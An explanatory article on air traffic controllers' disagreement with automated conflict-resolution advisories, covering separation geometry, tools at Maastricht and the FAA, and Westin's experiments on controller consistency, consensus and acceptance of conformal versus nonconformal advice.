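# Disagreement between air traffic controllers and automated conflict-resolution advice, and when personalised advice is worth its cost

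## What does a controller decide when two aircraft are in conflict, and what can software advise?

Air traffic control is the service on the ground that keeps aircraft apart and moves them through the sky in good order. Tower controllers look after take-offs and landings. En-route controllers look after the climb, the cruise and the descent in between, and they work mostly from a radar display. Engineers have tried for more than fifty years to automate parts of the en-route job. One of their more modest ideas is the resolution advisory: when two aircraft are going to pass too close, software works out a specific manoeuvre that would prevent it and proposes that manoeuvre to the controller. (Pilots use the same phrase for an emergency command from collision-avoidance equipment on board. That is a cockpit advisory, and a different thing.)

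Controllers do not always want the software's advice. They would often solve the conflict differently and just as safely, so some researchers fit the advice to the individual controller instead of giving everyone the solution that one algorithm ranks first. Whether this is worth the effort depends a good deal on what the controller is doing when the advice appears.

### The sector and the separation minimum

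A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, each handled by a small team. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, runs the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which covers the airspace between 24,500 and 66,000 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest recent account of the work there. The researchers watched two controllers on duty for two hours each, discussed their thinking with them when traffic allowed, and filled in the rest from earlier studies. Because they observed so few controllers and had not yet validated their flow charts by experiment, their sequence of steps is best read as typical of Maastricht, not as a rule for all controllers.

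Controllers at Maastricht sit in pairs. The tactical controller, or "executive controller", talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft in the sector apart. The planning controller, or "coordinating controller", deals with the neighbouring sectors and prepares the traffic before it arrives. Resolution advisories concern the tactical controller's work.

Controllers must keep aircraft apart by at least the separation minimum, a distance set by law. In en-route airspace this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course at NATS, the main British air navigation provider. Instructors there teach trainees a fail-safe style, which means arranging traffic so that the minimum should still hold if the controller gives no further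 instructions. Controllers therefore aim for a separation margin above the minimum, and the law does not set its size.

A conflict is a predicted loss of the required separation, not yet a collision risk. Two aircraft 4.5 nautical miles apart at the same level are still more than eight kilometres from each other, but the controller has failed at the central task of maintaining the required separation.

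Whether two aircraft are in conflict horizontally depends on how far apart they will be at their closest point of approach (CPA) on their present or proposed paths. If both fly straight at constant speed, they reach the CPA at time t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², where **r** is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and **v** is its relative velocity. The distance between them at that time is |**r** + **v**t|.

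In an invented example, two aircraft are level at 35,000 feet. Aircraft A flies east at 480 knots and is 64 nautical miles short of the point where the tracks cross. Aircraft B flies north at 420 knots and is 59.5 miles short of it. A reaches the crossing after 8 minutes and B after 8.5. That half-minute gap is too small to keep them 5 miles apart. The formula gives a CPA of 2.6 nautical miles, 8.2 minutes from now, and the distance drops below 5 miles at about 7.8 minutes.

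### One conflict, from detection to monitoring

According to de Rooij and colleagues, controllers look for conflicts while a flight is still approaching the sector, and they settle most of them when the pilot first calls in. For pairs already inside the sector, the controller compares flight levels first, since aircraft at well-separated levels need no further thought. The controller then compares directions, since diverging tracks are normally harmless. The controller takes on the harder job of comparing speeds only if both checks leave a doubt, as they do for A and B, which also fail the speed check.

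At this point the Maastricht controller can select the two flights in a tool called VERA, which projects both along their current tracks and shows the time to the CPA and the distance between them there. VERA ignores the vertical dimension and any upcoming turn or speed change, so the controller has to account for those. If nobody spots the pair, an automatic near-term alert puts an orange diamond in both labels once it predicts a loss of separation within 6 minutes. For A and B that happens a little under two minutes from now. The final, short-term alert is a flashing red and yellow symbol that appears 2 minutes before the predicted loss. By then, in most cases, the controller is already dealing with the conflict or has good reason to think the alert is premature.

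A controller who sees this conflict early has nearly eight minutes to act, while one who learns of it from the orange diamond has six.

The controller has to decide whether to act yet. "Wait and see" is a recognised option, because wind, or a clearance given to one of the aircraft for another reason, may remove a distant conflict. Under heavy workload, however, controllers tend to act at once, because a solved conflict no longer needs watching.

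The controller also has to choose which aircraft to move. Controllers regard a right-angle crossing like this one as easy, and they usually send the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Here B is slower, so it turns left and passes behind A.

Controllers have many manoeuvres to choose from. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) points out that they usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees, which makes 72 directions, and that there are about 20 flight levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. For two aircraft, that makes some 180 single instructions, not counting combinations. Most are useless, and no controller goes through them. Experienced controllers use standard solutions they already know and work out a new one only when the situation is unfamiliar.

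De Rooij and colleagues report some regular preferences in that library. Controllers rarely change speeds en route, because cruising aircraft have little room to fly faster or slower. They prefer solutions that also help the flight progress, such as a level closer to its sector exit level or a short cut to a point further along its route. When busy, they take the first satisfactory option and often add a larger buffer. A turn usually requires a second instruction later to return the aircraft to its route. A change of 1,000 feet would separate A and B without a turn, but centres commonly reserve alternate levels for traffic in opposite directions, so the aircraft that changes level could end up among oncoming flights.

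Timing changes what each manoeuvre achieves. The figures below follow from the same formula, with no wind and an instant turn.

| B's left turn | CPA if B turns now, 7.8 minutes before the loss of separation | CPA if B turns 2 minutes before it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 NM | 2.6 NM |
| 5° | 6.0 NM | 3.6 NM |
| 10° | 9.3 NM | 4.6 NM |
| 15° | 12.7 NM | 5.6 NM |

An early turn of 5 degrees is legal and barely lengthens B's flight, but it leaves one mile to spare on a prediction eight minutes ahead, so a controller will have to monitor it. An early turn of 10 degrees takes B further off its route and needs much less monitoring. Both are safe, and competent controllers could pick either.

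Finally, the controller gives the pilot the clearance by radio or data link, enters it in the system, and later checks that the aircraft is complying. At Maastricht, the flight label shows a warning if the crew has selected the wrong level or the aircraft is straying from its cleared route.

### Where an advisory enters, and who has the last word

An advisory should come after a conflict is detected and before the controller issues an instruction, when the controller would otherwise use a routine solution or start to devise one. For example, the advisory might be to turn aircraft B left by 10 degrees now. The controller can accept it, modify it (by turning B left only 5 degrees), reject it and do something else, or ignore it.

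The effect of ignoring a proposal depends on how much authority the software has. Under *management by consent*, the system carries out a proposal only if the controller explicitly accepts it. Under *management by exception*, the system carries it out unless the controller vetoes it within a set time, so a controller who disagrees has to notice, judge and cancel the proposal before the deadline. De Rooij and colleagues would require consent whenever a proposal moves an aircraft that the controller is directing personally. They also cite evidence that controllers pay less attention to flights they do not direct, which makes a veto over those flights a weaker safeguard than it may seem.

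Official plans use a finer scale. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A.3. Automation roadmap*, part of the European plan for modernising air traffic management, sets out four roles for the human:

- At level 1 the software displays all the feasible options and the human makes every decision.
- At level 2 the software offers an optimal solution, which the human evaluates, improves where necessary and has the final say on.
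- At level 3 the human decides which aircraft or tasks to hand over, and can override what the software then does.
- At level 4 the software runs on its own under human supervision, and suggests a return to a lower level when it nears the limits of its design.

Management by consent fits level 2. A veto is closer to level 3, although at level 3 the controller hands over whole flights instead of judging each proposal.

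The disagreement problem arises from the word "optimal" in level 2. Software can propose a manoeuvre that meets every safety requirement while the controller prefers a different one that also meets them all. The controller then has minutes, or less, to work out whether the proposal reflects something he or she has missed or only a different weighting of the same goals.

*Strategic conformance* is the degree to which a system's solutions and apparent reasoning match those of the human using it. A system can match one without the other. For example, it could advise the same left turn a controller would choose, but find it through a numerical search that no controller would carry out. Kent and colleagues think conformance is hard to get from optimisation, because controllers' preferences for tidy headings and familiar flows are very difficult to write into a cost function. The resulting paths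 can meet all the mathematical criteria but look erratic to the controller who has to read them out over the radio. De Rooij and colleagues favour simple rules that imitate controllers' own methods, and cite 2016 work by Westin, Borst and Hilburn for the view that such rules are more easily accepted and need less explaining.

### What is in service in 2026

Very little of this has reached working control rooms. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that no system anywhere automates the controller's decisions. They said existing tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. They belong to Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter that tests its own control software in simulation. The Maastricht clearance menu is a partial exception to their account. It marks headings and levels that would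 cause a loss of separation within 2 minutes, and controllers there can probe a clearance before they send it. But these tools only help controllers rule out bad options and don't recommend a good one, so the paper's main claim still holds.

On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited operations with SMART, an AI-assisted planning tool. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that gives the agency and the airlines a shared view of the airspace before flights depart. The "conflicts" in that document are mostly clashes between schedules, routes and capacity. Daleo, writing in *Flying* before the launch, quoted a director at the aerospace company Thales who put the intended horizon "somewhere between six months and up to hours before operation." SMART does not do tactical conflict resolution, which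 means changing headings, levels or speeds to remove a conflict expected within minutes, although some news coverage presented the tool as help for air traffic controllers.

According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. This process is too slow to resolve a conflict six minutes away, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA announced on 10 November that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres, and said the tool had rerouted 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes each. More than two dozen members of Congress had asked for a pause and for an account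 of the safety testing, which the announcement did not give.

The nearest thing to an operational advisory system is Eurocontrol's ARGOS, under development for Maastricht. Carvell and colleagues describe it as a prototype that is not yet in operation and is built on heuristics (hand-made rules of thumb) rather than recent AI methods. Eurocontrol's undated *ARGOS Factsheet* also describes it as a future system. The finished version is meant to show the controller the set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. Similarly, under the European roadmap, the continent's air traffic management is expected to be still at level 0, below all four of the roles above, in 2030, and at level 2 by 2035. These sources don't rule out a trial at Maastricht in late 2026, but there is no sign that ARGOS has entered regular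 service.

Its design already includes the kind of choice people disagree about. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, lists requirements to send each flight direct to its exit point if possible, climb it early, bring it down late, and keep solutions stable. The required spacing grows with the length of the prediction, from 5 nautical miles now to 6 at one minute ahead and 8 at eight minutes ahead. The early 5-degree turn for B gives only 6.0 miles, so it fails this requirement, while the 10-degree turn passes. A controller content to turn B by 5 degrees and watch it would therefore disagree with the software from the start. Nobody can yet say how often that would happen in daily service, because no such system is in regular use and the evidence on controllers and resolution advisories comes mainly from simulators.

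## Why do skilled controllers choose different safe solutions, and how steady are their choices?

The separation minimum is a constraint: a solution either keeps to it or fails. It does not settle which aircraft to move, when to move it or how far. Those choices depend on an objective, meaning whatever the controller wants to keep low once the aircraft are safe. One simple way to write an objective is as a weighted sum of costs:

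*total cost = w₁ × extra distance + w₂ × thinness of the margin + w₃ × instructions to give + w₄ × monitoring time + w₅ × sensitivity to prediction errors*

The best solution is the one with the lowest total among those that keep the minimum separation. The weights, w₁ to w₅, express how much a person minds each drawback. The law sets the minimum separation but not the weights, so two controllers can look at the same traffic and want different manoeuvres, both safe. A controller's *subjective optimum* is the best solution according to that controller's own weights.

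This sum is only a way of describing what controllers care about. They do not calculate it in their heads, and when a busy controller takes the first satisfactory option, that option may not minimise anything.

Engineers also choose the weights in an optimising program. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, notes that algorithms usually minimise measures such as path deviation and fuel burn, while research suggests that controllers favour robust solutions that take little effort. Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, interviewed approach controllers in Southern California because a mathematically optimal resolution may not be the best overall once human factors are considered. So when a controller and a program disagree, it may well be that neither has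 made a mistake.

### A crossing with no obvious answer

Two aircraft, A and B, are flying at the same level at 450 knots. A is heading east and B north, and each is D miles from the point where their tracks cross. They will reach it together, so their CPA is zero. Controllers commonly send the slower aircraft behind the faster one, but that doesn't help here because both are flying at the same speed.

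Suppose the controller turns A right through an angle θ, so that it passes behind B. The aircraft start √2·D apart, and as seen from A, B is coming straight at it. Because the speeds are equal, a turn of θ by one aircraft swings the direction of this relative motion by only half as much, θ/2. B's path relative to A therefore misses by

*miss distance = √2 · D · sin(θ/2)*

The table applies this to an early turn and a late one. The detour is the extra distance A flies if it returns to its original track at the same angle, as soon as it can without dropping below the chosen miss distance.

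| When A turns | To miss by 5 NM | To miss by 8 NM |
|---|---|---|
| D = 60 NM (8 minutes out) | 6.8° turn, 0.8 NM detour | 10.8° turn, 2.0 NM detour |
| D = 30 NM (4 minutes out) | 13.5° turn, 1.5 NM detour | 21.7° turn, 3.7 NM detour |

Waiting four minutes roughly doubles both the turn and the detour, but it improves the prediction. If one aircraft's ground speed differs from the forecast by 10 knots, the miss distance shifts by about 0.8 miles when the controller acts early and by less than 0.4 when the controller waits. A controller who acts early and aims for exactly 5 miles could therefore easily fall short. Aiming for 8 miles leaves room for the error but adds 1.2 miles of flying.

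How much margin a controller aims for depends on how they weigh it against extra distance flown. At 60 miles out, raising the miss distance from 5 to 6 miles adds 0.34 miles of flying, going from 7 to 8 adds 0.45, and going from 8 to 9 adds 0.50. If only distance and margin matter, a controller who would accept at most 0.30 miles of detour for each extra mile of separation will aim for 5 miles, while one who would accept up to 0.47 will aim for 8.

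Now suppose the more cautious controller notices the same conflict four minutes later. The first extra mile of separation now adds 0.63 miles of flying, more than this controller will accept, so the controller chooses 5 miles of separation instead of 8. (A real controller would add a margin for prediction error in both cases.) The controller's weights haven't changed, but anyone comparing recordings of the two occasions would see the same person solve the same conflict in two different ways.

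### Four ways to solve it

Westin describes four solutions to this kind of conflict, in which two aircraft of the same type and speed meet at right angles with a CPA of zero. He gives no figures for them, so the figures in the table come from the geometry above, for a turn at 60 miles and a miss distance of 8 miles.

| Solution | Turn | Total detour | Aircraft to instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes behind B | 10.8° | 2.0 NM | 1 |
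| B passes behind A | 10.8° | 2.0 NM | 1 |
| B passes ahead of A | 10.8° | 2.4 NM | 1 |
| Both turn | 5.4° each | 1.1 NM | 2 |

Under the international rules of the air, an aircraft must give way to one on its right, so here A must give way. Controllers often turn one aircraft behind the other regardless of this rule. They like this solution because it is "set and forget", needing little monitoring afterwards.

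Passing ahead takes a turn of the same angle, but the two aircraft close on each other more slowly. B has to hold its new heading for 8.8 minutes before the closest point, compared with 7.3 minutes if it goes behind. That makes the detour longer and gives the controller more to watch. Westin still considers passing ahead workable, and in one of his experiments other traffic interfered with the turn behind, which favoured the turn ahead.

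Turning both aircraft produces the smallest total detour, because the extra distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, so two small turns add less distance than one large one. Some controllers also think it is fairer to share the delay. But the controller then has to instruct two crews and bring two aircraft back on track.

A controller who cares most about distance would turn both aircraft, while a controller who cares most about workload would turn only one, sending it behind the other, and could use right of way to decide which. The distances range from 1.1 to 2.4 miles, a difference of about ten seconds of flying at 450 knots. With a difference this small, controllers have no strong reason to converge on one solution as they gain experience.

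### The same solution for different reasons

Two controllers can also choose the same manoeuvre for different reasons. Westin calls the manoeuvre the *product* and the reasoning behind it the *process*, and strategic conformance covers both.

Suppose that aircraft A is slightly slower than aircraft B, and that two controllers both turn A behind B. One does it because A is slower, the other because B is on A's right. In the next conflict, the slower aircraft has right of way, so the first controller turns the slower aircraft and the second turns the faster one. Software that had copied either controller's manoeuvre in the first conflict could not determine from that case alone which rule to apply in the second.

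Westin accepts that a person's solution doesn't show for certain how they reached it, though people often infer each other's reasons from their actions. He expects software that matches the human's solution to be most useful where there is no agreed standard for the best answer, as he thinks is the case in conflict resolution. Matching the human's reasoning would be more useful where such a standard exists, because software could then apply the human's own criteria more reliably than the human does. In a related paper, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn point out that the shortest path is not always the best solution and that the human may be the best judge in such cases. This is reasonable when the solutions differ by ten seconds of flying, but less persuasive when the human has overlooked a third aircraft.

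There is less evidence on controllers' reasons than on their manoeuvres, because experienced controllers find it hard to explain what they do. Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues tried to address this in *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*. They had 13 en-route controllers at Malmö, with an average of 17 years' experience, solve a simulated right-angle conflict with a CPA of zero. They then played back a recording of each controller's eye movements and asked for a commentary.

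Twelve of the 13 controllers said they used the predicted minimum distance between the aircraft when weighing up solutions. They differed more on other factors. Seven mentioned the point where an aircraft would ideally start its descent, seven mentioned its route, and four mentioned the wind. Four wanted to solve the conflict as early as possible, while another four said the timing depended on how busy the sector was. Even so, 11 preferred the same kind of solution, sending an aircraft direct to a later point on its route.

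The controllers seem to have agreed on the solution but reached it in quite different ways. However, other aircraft above and below the pair blocked the easy level changes, so the scenario itself favoured a lateral solution. The controllers may also not have mentioned things they thought were obvious. Meyer and colleagues suggest that controllers develop their decision-making individually because no standard beyond the operating procedures describes it in detail.

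Controllers may even differ over how dangerous a situation is before they consider how to resolve it. In *Individual Differences in the Effect of Vertical Separation on Conflict Detection*, 14 controllers judged the risk of conflict between pairs of aircraft. Their judgments did not differ when the aircraft were at the same level. When the vertical gap grew to 2,000 and then 4,000 feet, some controllers lowered their risk estimates much more than others did. A controller who still sees some risk at 2,000 feet will intervene in cases that a colleague leaves alone, however each of them weighs distance and workload.

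Where controllers work and how they were trained also affect their choices. Westin describes trials of an earlier Eurocontrol advisory tool, CORA, in which controllers from Lisbon preferred lateral solutions and controllers from Malmö preferred level changes. He also cites research that traced differences in working style to the trainee's instructor. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control (2025)* compares 16 papers, some of which report mostly heading changes and others mostly level changes, and attributes the disagreement partly to regional differences. Some of these differences would justify tailoring advice to each centre, which is much less work than tailoring it to each controller.

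### Do controllers repeat themselves?

Differences between controllers are only useful to a designer if they last. *Consistency* is how often one controller solves the same conflict the same way, and *consensus* is how much different controllers agree on the solution. Personalised advice needs high consistency, because otherwise there is no stable preference to copy, and low consensus, because otherwise one model would suit everyone.

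Westin measured both because, in an experiment on accepting advice, controllers had rejected about a quarter of the advisories that, unknown to them, repeated their own earlier solutions. One possible explanation was that their preferences were unstable, so he examined the preparatory sessions, in which they had solved the conflicts without advice.

The participants were 16 controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland. Twelve worked en-route positions, three were en-route trainees nearing the end of training, and one was a tower controller. Each faced four designed conflicts four times. Westin disguised the repeats by rotating the traffic picture and changing the names of aircraft and waypoints. Participants could change headings and speeds but not levels. When they selected an aircraft, a *solution space diagram* appeared around it and showed which headings were conflict-free. The simulator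 ran at four times normal speed, and each run lasted two minutes.

Westin counted a controller as consistent on a conflict if at least three of the four solutions matched. Whether two solutions match depends on how one describes them. Suppose a controller turns aircraft A behind aircraft B on one occasion and B behind A on the next. The solutions match in that the instructed aircraft goes behind both times, but they are opposites in terms of which aircraft ends up in front.

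Westin used three descriptions:

- how many aircraft the controller instructed, then which one, by what type of manoeuvre and in which direction
- whether the aircraft instructed first went ahead of the other or behind it
- which of the two aircraft passed ahead, however the controller arranged it

Solutions varied widely when classified by aircraft, type of manoeuvre and direction, ignoring the exact number of degrees. One conflict drew 32 different solutions in 63 attempts, and only one controller in 16 (6.3%) repeated a solution on it. Even on the conflict with the most agreement, only five did.

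On the question of which aircraft passed ahead, controllers looked much steadier. Between 43.8% and 100% of them were consistent, depending on the conflict. But the three-out-of-four test is easy to pass. If someone picks one of two options with probability p each time, the chance of at least three matching choices in four is

*p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p)³ + (1 − p)⁴*

This comes to 62.5% for a coin toss (p = ½) and close to 100% for a choice that nearly everybody makes nearly every time, where individual preference has little effect. Each of the four conflicts favoured one order, because without intervention one aircraft would have passed 2.5 to 3.2 miles ahead of the other. The last column below shows how many controllers would pass if all 16 were equally likely to keep that order and had no personal preference.

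| Conflict (crossing angle) | Different solutions | Attempts that kept the existing order | Controllers consistent on the order | Expected with no personal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (90°) | 20 | 92.2% | 93.8% | 97% |
| 2 (90°) | 32 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 68% |
| 3 (63°) | 27 | 76.6% | 81.3% | 81% |
| 4 (127°) | 19 | 93.8% | 100% | 98% |

The observed figures are close to the expected ones in three conflicts and well below them in the fourth, so these data give no evidence that individual controllers have their own preferences about which aircraft goes first. Controllers mostly made the same choice, which was to keep the aircraft in their existing order. A single rule, such as "leave the leading aircraft in the lead", would predict their choices about as well as a profile of each controller.

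Whether a controller sends the instructed aircraft ahead or behind looks a little more personal. On conflict 3, seven controllers consistently sent it ahead, five consistently sent it behind, and four were not consistent. Personalisation needs this kind of split. But attempts on this conflict divided almost evenly between ahead and behind, so about ten of the 16 controllers would have looked consistent by chance, compared with the 12 who did. On the other three conflicts, fewer controllers were consistent than expected if all of them had shared the same tendency, perhaps because the rotated traffic looked different to them each time.

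### A conflict that favours neither aircraft

Personal habits can show more clearly in a symmetrical conflict. Westin's second analysis used one, a right-angle crossing with a CPA of zero in which both aircraft had the same speed and distance to run. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) reports the same experiment person by person. The 14 participants were all Swedish. Nine were trainees about to start on-the-job training, and five were experienced controllers who handled approach rather than en-route traffic. They met the conflict four times among six decoy runs, at twice normal speed and again without level changes.

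Without intervention, the aircraft would lose separation 104 seconds into the run. A turn of about 30 degrees or more would prevent this, whether the aircraft passed ahead of the other or behind it. Passing behind added less distance, as in the crossing example.

The next table shows how many participants made the same choice at least three times out of four. Each row covers a choice between two main options, so if 14 people chose at random, about nine would meet that threshold.

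| Choice | Participants who repeated it at least 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|
| Instructed aircraft goes ahead or behind | 11 |
| Turn left or right | 8 |
| Which aircraft ends up in front | 8 |
| One instruction or two | 8 |
| Which aircraft to instruct first | 6 |

Only the choice between ahead and behind stands out, and it stands out more on a stricter test. Six participants made that choice the same way all four times, four always choosing behind and two always choosing ahead. If each choice were a coin toss, about two people would be that consistent. This is the best evidence in either experiment for a personal style in the useful sense, because the consistent participants did not all make the same choice.

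In all four runs, three of the experienced controllers turned one aircraft to pass behind the other, but they turned each aircraft twice. Across the whole group, eight of the 14 controllers split their choice of aircraft evenly like this. They may not have cared which aircraft they moved, or they may have chosen by its position on the screen. Westin had rotated two of the four runs through 180 degrees, so a controller who always moved the lower aircraft on the display would have picked each aircraft twice. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right, and the designers of an advisory system would need to know.

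Westin and colleagues also report that every participant was consistent by at least one of their descriptions. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because someone who chose by coin toss would pass at least one of four independent tests of this kind 98% of the time.

Some of the variation did not reflect the participants' preferences. In 22 of the 56 runs, participants gave the conflicting pair more than one instruction. In 13 of those runs, they gave two within ten seconds, which suggests they planned to turn both aircraft. In some of the remaining runs, they were correcting a failed first attempt, and in others they may have misread a light grey zone on the solution space diagram. Anyone training a program on these recordings would need to exclude those corrections.

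The timing of each participant's interventions also varied across the four runs. It varied by no more than 15 seconds for eight participants, including two who stayed within three or four seconds, and by 22 to 35 seconds for the other six. About nine in ten interventions came after the aircraft changed colour to show a conflict and before the louder warning. The colour change may therefore have set the timing as much as the person did, so these figures can't show when a controller would act without it.

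### Asking controllers what they prefer

Asking people for their preferences would be much easier than recording them, and the Swedish participants had some insight into their own habits. Westin and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.49) between how consistent participants thought they were and how steadily they chose between ahead and behind.

The controllers were less good at naming the manoeuvre. After the simulation, the researchers showed them a still picture of the conflict and asked how they would solve it. Four said they would turn QS1338 behind OM3185. Nobody proposed turning OM3185 behind QS1338, although turning it right to pass behind was one of the most common solutions they had used in the simulation. A questionnaire might therefore show that a controller prefers to turn one aircraft behind the other, but it would be a poor guide to which aircraft that controller will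 turn.

### What is steady enough to count as a preference?

To count as a personal preference, a choice has to recur more often than the conflict itself would explain, and it has to differ between people. Westin concludes that controllers are consistent in their higher-level choices and inconsistent in the details. The second half of that holds up well. The first half needs narrowing, because most of the higher-level choices he lists do not pass this test:

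- **Ahead or behind.** This is the best candidate. Individuals repeated it on the symmetrical conflict well beyond chance and differed from each other. On the Shannon conflicts the sign of it was weak.
- **Which aircraft ends up in front.** At Shannon controllers repeated this choice, but they also shared it, and the existing traffic explains most of it.
- **One aircraft or both.** On the symmetrical conflict participants did no better than chance. A few may have a real habit of turning both, since one person did so in all four runs.
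- **Which aircraft, which side, how many degrees and when.** Few people repeated these reliably enough for software to treat them as fixed tastes.

The list omits level changes, a standard tool in en-route control, because neither experiment allowed them. A preference for level changes over heading changes could be stronger than any preference Westin measured. The list also omits the size of the separation margin. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* reports that a later study of 34 controllers found that this margin affects whether they accept advice.

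Later work gives some support to the idea of personal styles. *Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Convolutional Neural Networks* describes models trained on individual controllers' choices, which predicted those choices better than general models did. The more consistent controllers were easier to predict. The survey cites a study by Guleria and colleagues in which the more experienced of eight controllers seemed to stick more closely to one strategy.

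Westin's Swedish data fit this pattern, but they cover very few people. All five experienced controllers were consistent in whether they sent one aircraft ahead of or behind the other, compared with six of the nine trainees. Four of the five experienced controllers preferred to send it behind. If experience makes controllers both steadier and more alike, the easiest controllers to model may also have the least need for a personal model.

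In January 2026, Kent and colleagues still considered it an open question how much controllers vary and whether conflict geometry or the local situation drives their strategy. In the small part of the job that Westin tested, geometry explains a lot of their choices, and the clearest remaining personal habit is a preference for one of two options. An advisory that followed this preference would still need some other basis for choosing the aircraft, the angle and the timing.

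## What does a disagreement cost when time is short?

Even an advisory that the controller rejects takes time, because the controller has to read it, compare it with any existing plan, and decide. The conflict is then still unresolved, and the aircraft have moved closer.

### Where the time goes

Suppose aircraft A and B are at the same level on crossing tracks, and the controller receives an advisory to turn A right by 15 degrees. To understand it, the controller has to find A and B among the other traffic and picture A on its new heading. This takes a moment even when the controller agrees with the advice.

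The comparison can take longer when the advice differs from the controller's own plan. If the software advises turning A right, a controller who was about to do that will recognise the plan at once. A controller who was about to turn B has to work out why the software picked A, and the advisory looks the same whether the controller has overlooked a third aircraft or the software only weighs distance differently. A controller with no plan yet must either check the advice from scratch or take it on trust. Westin sees a dilemma over timing, because controllers may blindly accept advice that comes before they have formed a view, but advice that comes after they have solved the conflict is redundant.

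The time lost by rejecting the advice also depends on whether the controller already has a plan. A controller who was ready to turn aircraft B can give that instruction straight away and loses only the time spent on the advisory, but one without a plan still has to solve the conflict.

How much the lost time matters depends on how far away the conflict is. The table gives the turn one aircraft needs to miss the other by 5 nautical miles in the symmetrical 450-knot crossing from the previous section.

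| Time to the crossing point | Turn needed now | Turn needed 30 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 6.8° | 7.2° |
| 4 minutes | 13.5° | 15.5° |
| 2 minutes | 27.3° | 36.6° |

A half-minute delay hardly matters eight minutes out, but it adds more than nine degrees to the turn two minutes out, when loss of separation is a minute and a half away. Real aircraft also need time to turn, so the figures in the bottom row would be worse in practice.

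Half a minute is a realistic time for a controller to solve a conflict in traffic they haven't been watching. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues timed eight retired American controllers in a NASA simulation. In one condition, the radar screen hid all traffic until the software detected a conflict. In the other, the controllers watched the traffic as usual and pressed a key when they spotted a conflict. They gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 49% of cases when the software detected the conflict, and in 59% when they detected it themselves. If one or both aircraft were climbing or descending, the figures fell to 36% and 43%.

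These controllers received no advice, so the study does not measure disagreement. Its timings are also imperfect, because controllers sometimes had to separate overlapping labels first when the hidden traffic reappeared, and may have pressed the key late in the other condition. A controller who has just rejected an advisory has at least looked at the right pair of aircraft, and probably needs less time than these controllers did.

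When very little time is left, designers can avoid the delay by not asking the controller. In *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, Homola, Martin and colleagues tested software that sent turns directly to the aircraft once a loss of separation was less than three minutes away. The participants worked with two to three times today's traffic and rated the acceptability of their overall role 4.33 out of 5, but they wanted more control over these late manoeuvres.

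### The MUFASA experiment

Westin measured how controllers responded to unwelcome advice in MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation), the European project whose preparatory sessions at Shannon appeared in the previous section. In the first week, the 16 controllers solved the conflicts by hand. The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advisories. In the fourth week, the same controllers met the conflicts again, now with advice they believed was automated.

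The advisories were replays of controllers' earlier solutions, not the output of a resolution algorithm. Half were conformal, meaning that they replayed the controller's own solution, with the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction. The other half were nonconformal, meaning that they replayed a colleague's solution to the same conflict, which also worked but differed in at least one of those respects. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

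Each advisory came with a beep and showed the proposed heading or speed in orange on the solution space diagram, next to a box with accept and reject buttons. Accepting sent the instruction to the aircraft immediately, while rejecting removed the proposal and left the controller to find another solution. The researchers had told the controllers that the advisories would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

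Each advisory expired after 15 seconds. In some runs the software then did nothing (management by consent), and in others it carried out the manoeuvre (management by exception). Controllers seldom let the time run out, so the two arrangements worked almost identically. Westin found no difference between them and combined the results.

| | Own solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
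| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Mean response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Mean time to accept | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Mean time to reject | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |
| Agreement rating, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |

The differences in acceptance, response time and agreement are all statistically significant (p = .005, .007 and .001). Across both kinds of advice, controllers took 6.9 seconds to reject a solution and 4.7 to accept one. One likely reason is that controllers can accept a solution once they see that it works, but usually want a better one in mind before they reject it. Rejections also include more of the difficult cases, which would take longer whatever the answer.

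Controllers took the extra second over a colleague's solution partly because they were slower both to accept and to reject it, and partly because they rejected it more often, and rejecting takes longer than accepting. Based on the figures in the table, they would have averaged about 5.6 seconds if they had accepted 75% of their colleagues' solutions too. So roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from slower judgements and one-third from the additional rejections.

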